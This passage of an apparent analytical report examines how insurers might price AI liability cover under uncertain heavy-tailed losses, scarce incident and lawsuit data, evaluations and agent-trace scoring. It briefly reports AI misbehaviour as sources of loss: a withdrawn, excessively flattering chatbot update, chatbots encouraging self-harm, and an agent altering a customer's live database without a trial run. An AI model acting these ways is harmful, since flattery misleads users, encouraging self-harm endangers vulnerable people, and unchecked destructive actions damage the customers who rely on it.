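| Limit ($ million) | γ = 2 | γ = 1 | γ = 0.8 | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.92 | 1.12 | 1.13 | 1.2 |
| 25 | 1.39 | 2.34 | 2.59 | 1.9 |
| 50 | 1.65 | 3.52 | 4.18 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 1.81 | 4.84 | 6.19 | 3.4 |

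An insurer that guesses wrong about the tail misprices a policy with a $10 million limit by less than a quarter, but with a $100 million limit it could be charging less than a third of what it needs. This is one good reason for specialist AI insurers to offer the modest limits they do, apart from how much capital they have.

Splitting a policy and comparing the parts also helps. The lower half of the worked policy, covering losses from $10 million to $35 million, costs between $1.4 million and $2.6 million. The upper half, covering losses from $35 million to $60 million, costs between $0.26 million and $1.6 million, a sixfold range. For any one tail, the two prices add up to the price of the whole policy, because the upper half pays only in years when the lower half has already paid in full. An insurer could keep the lower half and pass the upper half to a reinsurer that knows more about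 the tail, if one exists.

The insurer can also start from a premium and solve for γ. If the customer will pay only $2 million, the premium covers the expected loss and the cost of capital only when γ is at least about 1.7. If the underwriter finds nobody at the company who would defend a γ that high, the insurer has a reason to decline or to offer a lower limit without having to choose a single tail index.

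### The argument for charging the worst case

A bolder proposal is that the insurer should charge the worst-case premium and refuse to sell for less. The argument needs four premises:

1. The insurer has no defensible way of weighting the distributions in its set.
2. Without weights, it should judge a policy by the distribution that makes the policy look worst.
3. The set contains the distributions that the insurer ought to consider, and no others.
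4. The insurer can charge the resulting price, or is better off without the business.

The premise about weights is plausible for rare events, even where data are much better than for AI. Dietz and Niehörster cite estimates of the insured loss from a once-in-250-years Florida hurricane that range from $54 billion to $151 billion, and the three leading commercial modelling firms disagree. *Catastrophe insurance decision making when the science is uncertain* (Bradley, 2024) explains that testing the models against the past does little to resolve such disagreement, because the record contains so few relevant storms. Methods of scoring models also vary so much that an insurer could find one to support almost any reasonable answer.

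If the insurer falls back on equal weights for the values of γ, the total weight on tails with an infinite mean depends on which values it lists. With γ = 2, 1 and 0.8, that weight is two-thirds. Adding 1.8 and 1.6 to the list lowers it to two-fifths, even though the insurer has no new evidence.

### Why choose by the worst case?

Judging an option by its worst expected result is called *maxmin*. Gilboa and Schmeidler published axioms for the rule in 1989, and it can explain a pattern that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. When betting on the colour of a ball, most people prefer an urn with a known half-and-half mix to one with an unknown mix, whichever colour wins. No single estimate of the unknown mix can explain that preference, but a person who assumed the worst mix for each bet would share it.

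It is less obvious that a company should go by the worst case, since its shareholders can spread their money over many companies and might prefer it to go by averages. Walker and Dietz leave open whether maxmin is rational for a corporation, but they give it a better basis than a dislike of the unknown. Insurers already work under a limit on the probability of ruin, for example 1 in 200 a year under Solvency II. An insurer that wants to stay within that limit whichever model is right has to hold enough capital for the worst one. Walker and Dietz show that this adds an ambiguity load to the premium, on top of the expected loss and the usual charge for risk.

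On this reasoning, the worst case should determine only the capital, and the insurer can average the expected loss over its models. Dietz and Niehörster price hurricane cover this way for about 5 million Florida homes, using 15 models of hurricane activity. With capital for the worst model, the premium is $13.6 billion. It rises to $16.3 billion if they treat the worst model as true, because the other models no longer bring down the expected loss. For the worked policy, using an average expected loss with worst-case capital lowers the premium only from $4.2 million to $4.1 million.

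Even with capital requirements, maxmin has the drawback of counting only the most extreme distribution. Suppose one policy requires a premium of $4.2 million under a heavy tail and $1.6 million under a light one, while another requires $4.2 million under both. Maxmin prices them identically, though the first is never worse and may be much better. A single outlier can also determine the result. In the Florida study, one model based on sea-surface temperature differs greatly from the other 14 and alone determines the worst-case capital.

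### How large should the set be?

The weakest premise is the one about what the set contains. Bradley observes that theories of choice under ambiguity take the set of distributions as given and seldom explain what should determine its size. They also leave open whether the size should reflect the decision-maker's attitude or the evidence. If the insurer includes every model that someone could reasonably propose, many of the rules produce premiums that are not commercially viable. It could instead keep only the models within some distance of the best one, but it would then need a reason for choosing that distance.

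A common answer is to make the set large enough to contain the truth with 95 or 99 per cent confidence. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2026), in *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, object that people choose such levels without regard to the data or the decision. There is no reason to expect a 95 per cent set to lead to good decisions.

Gotoh and colleagues suggest choosing the radius by weighing a decision's ordinary cost against its *worst-case sensitivity*, the rate at which its worst-case cost rises as the radius grows from zero. The decision-maker solves the problem for a series of radii, plots the ordinary cost of each solution against its sensitivity, and increases the radius only as long as a small rise in cost brings a large drop in sensitivity. An insurer could use this method to compare limits or attachment points. It would have to avoid a Wasserstein ball of order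 1, because the sensitivity of expected shortfall is then 1/β for every contract that has room below its limit. For many φ-divergences, the sensitivity of an expected cost is the standard deviation of that cost, which differs between layers.

The insurer can see from the curve what it gives up for more caution, but someone still has to pick a point on it, which is probably unavoidable. For the worked policy, arguing about whether γ could be 0.8 seems more honest than arguing about whether δ should be $260,000, even though the two choices affect the price similarly.

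### Losing business, and winning it

Bradley notes that competition makes individual insurers price takers in practice. They accept the going premium and decide whether to write policies at that rate, and how many. An insurer that charges $4.2 million when its rivals charge $2 million will sell no policies and so collect no claims data, which may be a bigger disadvantage in a new market than in an established one.

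The usual reply is that some business is not worth having. A number of insurers and reinsurers failed after Hurricane Andrew struck Florida in 1992, mainly because, according to Dietz and Niehörster, they had relied on losses from the previous two decades. Those decades were unusually quiet, with about 1.5 intense Atlantic hurricanes a year, compared with 2.2 a year since 1944. An insurer that had charged more than its rivals in the 1980s would have lost customers but survived.

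Competing insurers also face the *winner's curse*. Suppose the right premium for the worked policy is $3.5 million, and five insurers each make an independent estimate that is equally likely to fall anywhere between $2 million and $5 million. Their estimates are correct on average, but the customer buys from the cheapest insurer, and the lowest of five such estimates averages $2.5 million. If insurers quote what they estimate, the one that wins the business undercharges by $1 million on average. With ten insurers, it undercharges by over $1.2 million on average.

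This is a strong reason for an insurer to quote more than its own estimate, even if it is indifferent to ambiguity. But it doesn't support the worst-case premium, because the right addition depends on the number of rivals and how much their errors differ, not on the most extreme distribution in any insurer's set. If all five insurers buy the same model, they make much the same error and the winner's curse largely disappears, though they may then all be wrong together.

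Losing business to a less cautious rival is not always a mistake. In one of Bradley's examples, an insurer that considers three different loss curves needs $7 million of extra capital to cover a band of rare losses, while a reinsurer that relies on only one of those curves needs $5 million. Both can gain if the reinsurer covers that band. Whether this is efficient or reckless depends on why the reinsurer trusts its curve, and an observer can't tell that from the price.

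### Less extreme rules

Several rules fall between averaging the models and assuming the worst. In the published version of their paper, also called *Ambiguity and Insurance*, Dietz and Walker (2017) set the capital requirement by putting a weight α on the most pessimistic estimate and 1 − α on the most optimistic, so that it reflects both the range of estimates and the insurer's attitude to ambiguity. Setting α = 1 gives the worst case. For Florida, α = 0.5 gives a premium of $11.3 billion, three times the expected loss, and α = 1 raises that by 20 per cent. Dietz and Niehörster also price cover for 3,000 low-income homes in Dominica, where the ambiguity comes from six assumptions about building quality. Raising α from 0.5 to 1 there adds 43 per cent to the premium. They suggest that an insurer compare the premiums that different values of α imply and choose one it finds acceptable.

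The *smooth* rule uses all the models and needs a weight for each. It applies a convex function φ to the premium under each model, takes the weighted average of the results, and converts that average back into a premium. Because φ is convex, models with higher premiums count for more than they would in an ordinary weighted average. The more sharply φ curves, the closer the result is to the worst case.

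The table applies these rules to the worked policy with γ = 2, 1 and 0.8. The weighted rule here averages the highest and lowest expected shortfall, and the expected loss is the average of the three.

| Rule | Premium ($ million) |
|---|---|
| Weighted, α = 0.5 | 2.9 |
| Equal odds on the three tails | 3.2 |
| Weighted, α = 0.75 | 3.5 |
| Smooth, equal weights, φ(c) = e^c with c in $ million | 3.6 |
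| Worst case | 4.2 |

All of these are at least 75% higher than the $1.6 million premium for γ = 2. An insurer that rejects maxmin but takes the heavier tails seriously still has to charge much more than its lightest-tailed model implies. Including γ = 0.8 in the list affects the premium more here than the choice between the rules does.

Equal odds lead to a higher price than α = 0.5 because two of the three tails are heavy. In the hurricane studies, however, blending the models with equal weights gave lower premiums than α = 0.5. Models can be blended by averaging the probabilities they assign to each loss or the losses they assign to each probability. In Florida, averaging the probabilities gave the lower premium, below the premium from 12 of the 15 models alone. If the insurer sets capital by expected shortfall, averaging the probabilities cannot give a lower premium than averaging the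 losses, because the expected shortfall of a mixture, unlike its VaR, is never below the average of the models' separate figures.

Bradley's own proposal makes the size of the set depend on the stakes. Scientists would arrange the distributions in nested sets, with the best-supported ones in the smallest set and more confidence in each larger set. The insurer would decide how much confidence a decision calls for, take the smallest set that provides it, and charge the highest premium that any distribution in that set gives. It might price a $1 million policy on γ = 2 alone and consider every γ down to 0.8 for a $50 million policy. This matches how careful people behave and avoids applying extreme caution to small policies. However, it needs experts who can rank the distributions, and the insurer must still choose the required level of confidence.

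### How underwriters and actuaries price ambiguity

Survey experiments give some idea of which rule insurance professionals follow when they aren't given one. Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011), in *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, questioned 80 people at US insurers in 2008, about two-thirds of them actuaries. Each priced three hypothetical policies, one each for fire, flood and hurricanes. The insurer covered 1,000 homes and would pay a claim of $100,000 for each home damaged. Two modelling firms estimated the yearly probability of damage. They either agreed on 1 per cent, agreed on a range from 0.5 to 2 per cent, or disagreed, with one firm saying 0.5 per cent and the other 2 per cent. The respondents gave the lowest premium per home they would accept, excluding administrative and capital costs.

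| What the firms reported | Expected loss at the average probability | Median premium | Geometric mean premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 1% | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,281 |
| Both 0.5% to 2% | $1,250 | $1,500 | $1,596 |
| One 0.5%, the other 2% | $1,250 | $1,925 | $1,668 |

Cabantous and colleagues report that mean premiums were 25 per cent higher for the shared range than for the known risk, and 30 per cent higher for the disagreement. Both differences were statistically significant, but they are weaker evidence of ambiguity aversion than they seem, because a respondent who just used the plain average of 0.5 and 2 per cent, which is 1.25 per cent, would also have charged 25 per cent more. On the geometric means, the mark-up over that average is 28 per cent for the shared range and 33 per cent for the disagreement, compared with a mark-up of 28 per cent for the known risk.

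They tried to allow for this by subtracting the average expected loss from each premium, but they subtracted $1,125 instead of the correct $1,250. With the correct figure, the mean excess is about $860 for the shared range and $820 for the disagreement, compared with $632 for the known risk. There is still a gap in dollars, but almost none as a proportion of the expected loss.

The medians are better evidence. The typical respondent charged exactly the expected loss when the probability was known, 20 per cent more than the average expected loss for the shared range, and 54 per cent more for the disagreement. A strict maxmin insurer would have charged $2,000 in both ambiguous cases, which is close to the median for the disagreement. Of the 80 respondents, 41 charged more in both ambiguous cases than for the known risk, 16 in only one, and 23 in neither.

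Disagreement between the firms made respondents doubt their competence on house fires but not on hurricanes. When the firms agreed about house fires, all 26 respondents considered both competent, but only 15 of 25 did when the firms disagreed. For hurricanes the proportion was about two-thirds either way, and half the respondents found it unusual for two firms to agree on a precise figure. Insurers seem to treat conflicting estimates as a sign of poor work only when they think there was enough data to settle the question.

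In an earlier study, *Pricing Insurance and Warranties*, Hogarth and Kunreuther (1992) asked actuaries to advise a computer manufacturer on the price of a warranty. The actuaries suggested considerably higher prices when the probabilities were ambiguous. Some explained in writing how they had reached their figures. According to Dietz and Niehörster, most of them started with the expected loss, and the majority of those then applied a rough multiplier, such as adding 25 per cent.

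Both studies used hypothetical policies, and the 2008 respondents left out capital costs, which make up most of the premium on a high layer. On such a layer, the rule of thumb of adding 25 per cent would cover only a small error in the tail index. It raises the worked policy's premium for γ = 2 to $2.1 million, which is enough only if the true tail index is at least about 1.7. Dietz and Niehörster would instead keep such multipliers as a margin against losses worse than any model in the set predicts.

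## Whether AI loss records can anchor the calculation

Every method described so far assumes that records describe ordinary losses well and that future losses will come from the same process as past ones. A ball needs a fitted model at its centre, a convex tail needs the probability and density of losses at some threshold, and an estimate of the tail index needs at least a few dozen large losses. The Danish fire data that several researchers used had more than 2,000 claims with known amounts, and fire risk changes slowly. AI insurers have thousands of recorded incidents but loss amounts for very few of them, and the systems that cause the losses change within months.

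### Incident databases

The largest public records are databases of incidents in which an AI system directly or indirectly caused harm. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combined three of these databases and counted 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. About two-thirds come from an OECD monitor that groups news reports about the same event.

The study has no figures for what the incidents cost the companies involved. With those figures, nine thousand losses would be plenty for estimating a tail. Company filings are little help. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 incidents to the US securities filings of the companies that provided or deployed the system, and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2 per cent of them. In half the cases, the filings didn't even mention the type of risk, before or after the incident. Private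 companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't make these filings.

The databases also don't record how much people used the systems. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) explains that a raw count mixes the willingness to report harm, the amount of AI in use and the harm per use. An insurer needs the harm per use, but usage figures are mostly private. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough estimate by AIUC, the specialist insurer. From 2023 to 2025, AIUC's index of incidents doubled each year and its index of usage grew 4.5-fold each year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80 per cent over the two years. An insurer looking only at the count would have thought the technology was becoming more dangerous. Trout and colleagues consider the data too noisy for strong conclusions,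 and add that the worst incidents seem to be getting more severe.

One entry in a database of AI harms could correspond to a single claim, to thousands, or to none. Mengesha and colleagues searched a database for cases in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. For 2024 they found two entries, each describing one person. For 2025 they found twelve, which together represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases because a few were general reports about large numbers of users.

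News coverage also determines which failures the databases record. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) classifies 133 incidents from the second half of 2025 and finds 81 cases of misuse and 36 of unreliable output, but very few of bias or gradual decline in a model's performance, probably because companies don't disclose those failures. Biased hiring tools are among the more likely sources of insured claims, so the databases may be least complete where insurers most need them. New reporting laws will not help much. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act requires incidents to be reported to authorities but not published, and that California's law covers only a few frontier developers and the most serious harms.

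### Lawsuits and claims

Lawsuits are closer to what a liability insurer pays for, but published counts differ. A report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, MIT and the insurer Testudo found just over 700 US lawsuits related to generative AI from 2020 to 2025, according to Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026). Trout and colleagues cite about 800 suits by US consumers in 2025 alone. The two sources give similar growth for that year, 137 and 140 per cent, so they probably differ in what they count as an AI lawsuit. The mix of cases also varies by source. Copyright makes up 11 per cent of the suits in the Gallagher Re report but is the largest category in J.S. Held's tracker, according to the firm's *Copyright Cases Dominate as Regulatory and Product Liability Challenges Emerge* (2026).

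The number of filings is also a poor measure of losses. In October 2026, eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI on the same day. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the attorneys general filed separately but shared counsel, and that their complaints have long passages in common. A tracker could record eight suits for what an insurer might treat as one event. Many other suits end in private settlements, often years after the harm, so the public never learns the amount. An insurer may also have to pay to defend a suit that fails.

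Insurers' own claims data would be the best evidence, but the industry has published a survey instead. The broker Gallagher, Gallagher Re's parent company, asked insurance professionals about AI for the first time in 2026. One in five said that clients had suffered losses or made claims because of AI. Of those, just over half said the losses were fully covered, 44 per cent said they were partly covered and 3 per cent said they were uninsured. The wider survey had more than 1,200 respondents, according to Carrier Management (2026), but the published accounts do not give the number of insurance professionals or the size of any loss.

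Converting the answer "one in five" into a claim frequency also requires knowing how many clients each respondent has. If each has 20 clients, it implies that about 1.1 per cent of clients had a loss. If each has 200, it implies about 0.1 per cent. For the policy priced in the previous section, a tenfold difference in how often losses reach the layer can change the premium by up to tenfold. Gallagher's specialists add that it is hard to tell whether AI caused a loss or was only part of a larger problem.

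### The Anthropic settlement as a data point

Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors is by far the largest AI loss with a known amount. The Royal Gazette describes it as a record copyright recovery. An insurer must decide whether to include it in the data, because doing so could make the estimated tail much heavier.

Anthropic's settlement with book authors probably does not belong in the loss data for a policy sold to a deployer. The authors sued over the books Anthropic used to train its models, and an airline that runs a chatbot does not train one. The settlement clearly belongs in the data for a frontier developer, but there are only a few such companies, and one settlement is weak evidence of how often they will face another. The amount also covers a whole class of authors, so it depends on how many people one decision affected as well as on the harm to each.

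### What twenty large losses can show

Suppose an insurer overcomes all these problems and collects 20 large losses with reliable amounts. It applies the Hill estimator, which infers the tail index from the relative sizes of the largest losses, and gets 1.5. With a standard error of roughly 1.5/√20, the 95 per cent interval is

1.5 ± 1.96 × 1.5/√20, or about 0.84 to 2.16.

At the lower end of the range, a tail index of 0.84, the average loss is infinite, as is expected shortfall for losses without a cap, while at the upper end, 2.16, even the variance is finite. A policy limit narrows the difference, but it remains large. The policy from the previous section, which covers losses between $10 million and $60 million, would cost $4.0 million a year at a tail index of 0.84, $2.3 million at 1.5 and $1.5 million at 2.16.

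If the estimate stayed at 1.5, the insurer would need 35 large losses before the interval excluded an infinite mean. With an estimate of 1.2 it would need 139, and with 1.1 it would need 465. Heavier tails therefore require more data, and large losses in this market are still few.

If all 20 losses exceeded $10 million and the insurer adds the Anthropic settlement as a twenty-first, the estimate drops from 1.5 to 1.14 and the premium rises from $2.3 million to $3.1 million. Deciding whether one loss is relevant thus changes the price by about a third.

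These intervals are also valid only if every large loss is equally likely to be recorded, but journalists are more likely to report bigger losses. If a loss ten times as large is twice as likely to enter the record, the chance of being recorded grows like x^0.3, and recorded losses have a tail index 0.3 lower than actual ones, so a true index of 1.5 would look like 1.2. Confidential settlements may instead make the tail look lighter than it is, because companies have the most reason to hide the largest amounts. Nobody knows which effect is stronger. Collecting more losses in the same way would narrow the intervals without correcting the bias.

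### A loss process that keeps changing

The other premise is that next year's losses will follow the same distribution as past ones. AI developers replace their models within months, and sometimes change a model's behaviour without changing its name. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update days after releasing it because it made the chatbot excessively flattering. An insurer's records would list the versions before, during and after that update as the same product.

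Trout and colleagues report that the length of task an AI agent can complete without help doubles about every four months, and conclude that loss data lose their value in months instead of years. Courts are much slower, so by the time a judgment or settlement sets the amount of a loss, the developer may have retired the model that caused it.

Several other things change at the same time:

- **Uses.** Companies' AI use tends to jump when they move from a trial to normal operations, according to AIUC's partners. A policy priced during the trial may cover far more activity by the time it ends.
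- **Attackers.** According to Gallagher, malicious actors are behind the overwhelming majority of recorded incidents with direct losses above $1 million, and they adopt new tools quickly. In April 2026, Anthropic unveiled a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser, and at first it restricted access to give defenders time to patch their systems.
- **Law.** Many of the states' claims against OpenAI echo those that they had recently settled with Meta, as Bernard and Hendrix note. If such claims succeed, chatbot behaviour that cost nothing in earlier years could become expensive without any change in the technology.

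If older losses become less relevant, adding more years of data eventually stops improving the estimate. Suppose an insurer sees 20 large losses a year and gives each year's losses half the weight of the next year's. Even an endless record then provides only as much information as three years of current data, or 60 losses. With an estimated tail index of 1.5, the confidence interval never gets narrower than about 1.12 to 1.88. If relevance halves every six months, the record is equivalent to about 33 losses and the interval is 0.99 to 2.01, which still includes values for which the mean loss is infinite. In a stable market, where old losses stay relevant, ten years of data would have narrowed the interval to between 1.29 and 1.71.

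The same limit applies to the radius of a Wasserstein ball. If losses are stable, the distance between the fitted distribution and the true one shrinks as data accumulate, so the insurer can reduce the radius. But if next year's average loss is $500,000 higher than the historical average, the order-1 Wasserstein distance between the historical distribution and next year's is at least $500,000, even if the insurer has measured the past perfectly. A radius of that size adds $50 million to the expected shortfall of uncapped losses at β = 0.01. The insurer must choose the radius by judging how much the world could change in a year, which it cannot learn from past losses.

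Insurers have sometimes priced new technologies well with very little data. Trout and colleagues note that nuclear insurers estimated about one serious accident per 400 reactor-years, which proved to be the right order of magnitude, while the estimate in a government report of the time was one in 20,000. This is encouraging for expert judgement, but they also estimate that building reactors, running them and learning from the results takes about 50 years, compared with about eight months for AI agents. AI underwriters would therefore have to make a new judgement almost every year.

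### How cover changes the risk

Selling a policy can change the losses it covers. *Moral hazard* is the tendency of insured people or companies to take less care because someone else will pay. Suppose a deployer spends $200,000 a year on staff who check an agent's payments, and this prevents an average of $300,000 in losses. Without insurance, the checks are worth their cost. If a policy pays 90 per cent of every loss, the checks save the deployer only $30,000, so it would save money by dismissing the staff. The insurer's expected claims would then rise by $270,000 a year. Records from uninsured companies would not include this increase, so a price based on them would be too low.

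Insurers usually respond by leaving part of each loss with the policyholder or making cover conditional on certain precautions, but they have to check that the precautions exist. Joerg Proeve, a consultant and former cyber insurance executive, recalls in Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* that applicants for cyber cover routinely said they used multi-factor authentication but half the time hadn't deployed it properly.

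The companies that buy cover may also be riskier than average, a problem called *adverse selection*. In a survey by the Geneva Association, an insurance research body, companies that used generative AI heavily or had suffered serious incidents tended to be more interested in insurance.

Insurance can also make losses rarer. Trout and colleagues describe how malpractice insurers and US anaesthetists pooled claims data, developed safer practices and cut premiums by 15 to 25 per cent for those who adopted them. Deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. If AI insurers reduced losses in a similar way, their older loss records would overstate the risk.

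### Pricing from model evaluations

Because claims data are scarce and quickly go out of date, some insurers test the AI system directly. Armilla has drawn on more than 500 evaluations of AI systems, and AIUC runs thousands of simulated attacks on a system before certifying and insuring it. Trout and colleagues recommend using evaluation scores as "quasi-actuarial data". Trout works at AIUC, so the recommendation supports the company's business.

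Gallagher Re disagrees, saying in a June 2026 report quoted by Insurance Thought Leadership that current evaluation methods "were not designed for underwriting and are not fit for that purpose". It mainly criticizes benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks on which developers compare their models. According to Global Reinsurance, Gallagher Re argues that a model can score well and still make inconsistent decisions or fail in ways that are hard to notice. Developers also tune models to the published tests, which inflates the scores, and they restrict access to the most capable models, so outsiders often cannot test them.

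Gallagher Re disagrees with Armilla and AIUC less than it appears to. It wants tests that use realistic inputs, include attacks, and are repeated as developers update their models. Armilla and AIUC would say they already do some of this. Their tests have a major advantage over claims data because an insurer can rerun them on every new release instead of waiting years for courts to settle the losses.

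Even a good test provides only part of what an insurer needs to set a price. Proeve says the test result has to predict how often losses occur, then how much they cost, and then how they add up across many policies. He has seen no public demonstration of this. He also objects that Armilla and AIUC are evaluating systems they want to insure, so their results are not independent.

The number of tests also limits what evaluations can show about rare failures. If a system passes 10,000 realistic tests without a failure, the insurer can be 95 per cent confident that it fails in fewer than about 3 in 10,000 tasks. A deployer that runs a million tasks a year could still have about 300 failures. To show with the same confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million, the insurer would need about 3 million tests without a failure. Evaluations can therefore help an insurer estimate how often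 claims occur, but they provide very little evidence about the tail index, which depends on the cost of the rarest failures.

### Losses modelled from agent traces

A *trace* is the log of every action an AI agent takes during a task. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, propose pricing each task from its trace, together with what the agent could damage at that particular customer. Their method has three steps:

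1. Sort the agent's actions into classes such as reading, writing, deleting or making a payment.
2. Score each action by how widely it could spread harm, how uncertain it is, when it occurs, and how clearly the log would show that the agent caused the loss. Multiply the result by how irreversible the action is, so that reading a file scores zero.
3. Combine the average score with the average of the worst scores, convert the result into a probability of failure, and multiply by the likely loss under the policy's terms.

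In one example, an agent repairs some code and then alters a customer's live database. The trace has ten actions, and nearly all the risk comes from the database change, which the agent made without a trial run. The method gives a 22.1 per cent chance of failure and a $29,200 loss if failure occurs, so the expected loss is $6,453. Expected shortfall at β = 0.05 is about $18,300. The premium is $12,324, which is the sum of the expected loss increased by 5 per cent, 30 per cent of the expected shortfall, and a $50 fee.

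On 25,000 simulated tasks, this pricing had an average error of $569, compared with $17,700 when every customer paid the same premium. However, the simulation generates each trace from the task's true probability of failure with a little noise, so that probability is easy to estimate from the trace. Real traces are much less informative. On 5,000 logs from coding agents, the score ranked a failed task above a successful one 64 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50 per cent. A neural network trained on the same kind of logs reached 68 per cent.

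Xu and colleagues also used the scores to decide which actions a person should review before the agent carried them out. On 1,000 real coding traces, reviewing 19 per cent of tasks cut expected shortfall at β = 0.05 by 72 per cent. These losses are modelled, with dollar amounts that come from rules based on 31 public cases instead of insurance claims. An expert audit left 295 of 300 labels unchanged, but that shows only that the rules are reasonable. Xu and colleagues say the results are not final insurance rates.

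The approach could still help an insurer understand ordinary losses much better, because agents produce traces every day and each new model produces its own. It also ties the price to what the customer lets the agent do. It works only for agents with a defined role and limited permissions, and Xu and colleagues advise against using it for open-ended agents.

It does not help with the extreme tail. The simulation calculates the average size of a loss from the formula for a lognormal distribution, whose mean is always finite, so it excludes by assumption every tail with an index of 1 or below.

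### Borrowed claims data

The remaining option is to borrow data from older kinds of insurance. Cyber insurance seems the closest match, and some cyber insurers now add AI questions to their existing rating systems. Where AI causes a familiar kind of loss, such as a leak of customer records, past cyber claims are a reasonable guide to the cost.

For other AI losses, cyber records have a gap that more data cannot fill. Risk & Insurance notes that cyber policies typically do not cover bodily injury, defamation, copyright infringement or financial loss from a chatbot's false statements. Cyber claims files therefore contain almost no such losses. Xu and colleagues use 10,037 incidents from a public database of security breaches to check that their model includes the right types of loss, not to set prices. An insurer also cannot assess an AI agent from outside, as it can a company's network. Proeve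 points out that scanning a public chatbot does not show which payments an agent may approve. Cyber losses have also been unstable. A surge in ransomware in 2020 and 2021 drove premiums up abruptly.

Trout and colleagues suggest also using decades of claims from product liability, professional negligence and intellectual property. This makes sense for estimating the cost of a single injury, because a court may value a death similarly whether a car or a chatbot caused it. But the largest losses depend mostly on how many people one AI failure injures, and older claims are a poor guide to that because a developer can deliver the same faulty update to millions of users at once.

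## Whether catastrophic AI losses continue the pattern of smaller ones

An insurer that estimates a tail index from losses of $10 million and applies it to losses of $10 billion assumes that the same process produces both. This is reasonable for fires, because a fire that destroys a factory usually starts like one that destroys a single room. AI losses have more varied causes. A chatbot that invents a refund policy costs its owner a few hundred dollars when a customer believes it. An attack on a power grid aided by a frontier model requires a capable model, safeguards that fail, an attacker and a vulnerable grid. An insurer can learn very little about how often those four conditions coincide by counting wrong refund answers.

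### When a smooth tail is plausible

The size of some AI losses depends mainly on one factor. If a developer releases a faulty update, for example, the damage depends mostly on how many people use it, which could be ten or ten million. A power law is a natural guess for the distribution of such losses, and researchers have tested a similar guess for cyber insurance.

Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, asked whether cyber catastrophes, which they define as events costing the economy at least $1 billion, follow the same distribution as smaller events with several victims. They used a language model to sort insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 and found more than 150 of these smaller events and four known catastrophes. The researchers measured each event by its number of victims, adjusted for how many claims they had from that year,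 because the claims did not show full economic losses. A power law with a tail index of 0.74 fitted well, which makes an event ten times as large about 5.5 times rarer. The three largest events were all catastrophes, and the fourth catastrophe was among the ten largest.

This is decent evidence of a continuous pattern up to the largest loss among the four, about $1.7 billion. Beyond that, Henderson and colleagues extrapolate that an event 100 times as large as the biggest in their data will occur about once in 206 years, but that figure is an average of estimates from resampled data sets, and those estimates have a standard deviation of 621 years. The fit also implies an event ten times as large as the biggest about once in 28 years, but by one count nine of that size occurred between 1998 and 2026. Henderson and colleagues point out that most of the historical losses came before 2005 and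 that victim counts match economic losses only roughly.

They assume that no other mechanism takes over at larger sizes, and their data could not reveal one. If a separate kind of catastrophe had a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year, five years of claims would have a 0.05 per cent chance of including one. If the claims did not include one, the power law would fit them as well as if such catastrophes were impossible.

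The true tail could also be lighter than the fitted one. Henderson and colleagues note that people react to a disaster as it grows. During the NotPetya attack, for example, companies that heard about it switched off their computers before it reached them. An AI failure that spread within minutes would leave people less time to react.

According to Trout and colleagues, the worst AI incidents have progressed from invented refund policies in 2022 to wrongful-death suits in 2025. The suits arose after people began using chatbots for other purposes, which led to a different kind of harm rather than larger refund errors. This makes it hard to predict future losses by extending a trend from past incidents.

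### A catastrophe that the record misses

Suppose a frontier developer has a 10 per cent chance each year of a loss above $100 million. Its ordinary losses above that amount follow a power law with γ = 2, so expected shortfall at β = 0.01 is $632 million. Suppose it also faces a separate catastrophe that would cost $100 billion and has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year.

The catastrophe adds $10 million (0.0001 × $100 billion) to the expected yearly loss. It also accounts for a hundredth of the worst 1 per cent of years, so it raises expected shortfall by about $1 billion, to $1.63 billion. A century of records would still have a 99 per cent chance (0.9999^100) of containing no such event.

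In that likely case, the insurer sees about ten losses above $100 million and estimates a tail index near 2. This implies that a loss above $100 billion has a yearly chance of 1 in 10 million, which is a thousand times too low. Better statistics would not help, because the estimate is correct for the ordinary losses. If the catastrophe does occur, adding it to ten ordinary losses lowers the Hill estimate from 2 to 0.92, which wrongly implies that the average loss is infinite.

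The catastrophe forms a separate bump in the loss density, far to the right of the ordinary losses. This violates the assumption of a convex tail. Deo's rate-preserving method also fails, because it extends the pattern of moderately large losses.

A power law with an index of 1 would give a loss above $100 billion the right probability, 1 in 10,000, but it would also give a loss above $10 billion a probability of 1 in 1,000 and one above $1 billion a probability of 1 in 100. An insurer with a long record and no billion-dollar losses might rightly reject such a heavy tail. It might then wrongly conclude that it is safe from the catastrophe, because the absence of medium-sized disasters is evidence against a large one only if they have the same cause.

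### Which ambiguity sets include it

An ambiguity set is supposed to protect the insurer against errors in its nominal model, but Deo notes that a φ-divergence ball contains no distribution that gives positive probability to an event the nominal model rules out. If the nominal model is a list of past losses, or a simulation that leaves out attacks on infrastructure, increasing the ball's radius will not add the missing events.

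A fitted power law has no largest loss, so reweighting can make a $100 billion loss more likely. With γ = 2, raising the chance of a loss above that amount from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 10,000 requires a chi-squared radius of 0.1. With γ = 3, reaching the same 1 in 10,000 requires a radius of 100, because the nominal probability is a thousand times smaller. The lighter the fitted tail, the larger a φ-divergence ball must be to make the catastrophe that likely.

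A Wasserstein ball includes distributions that put probability on any loss, even one the nominal model rules out. Including the catastrophe means moving a probability of 0.0001 by about $100 billion, which takes a radius of about $10 million for order 1 and about $1 billion for order 2.

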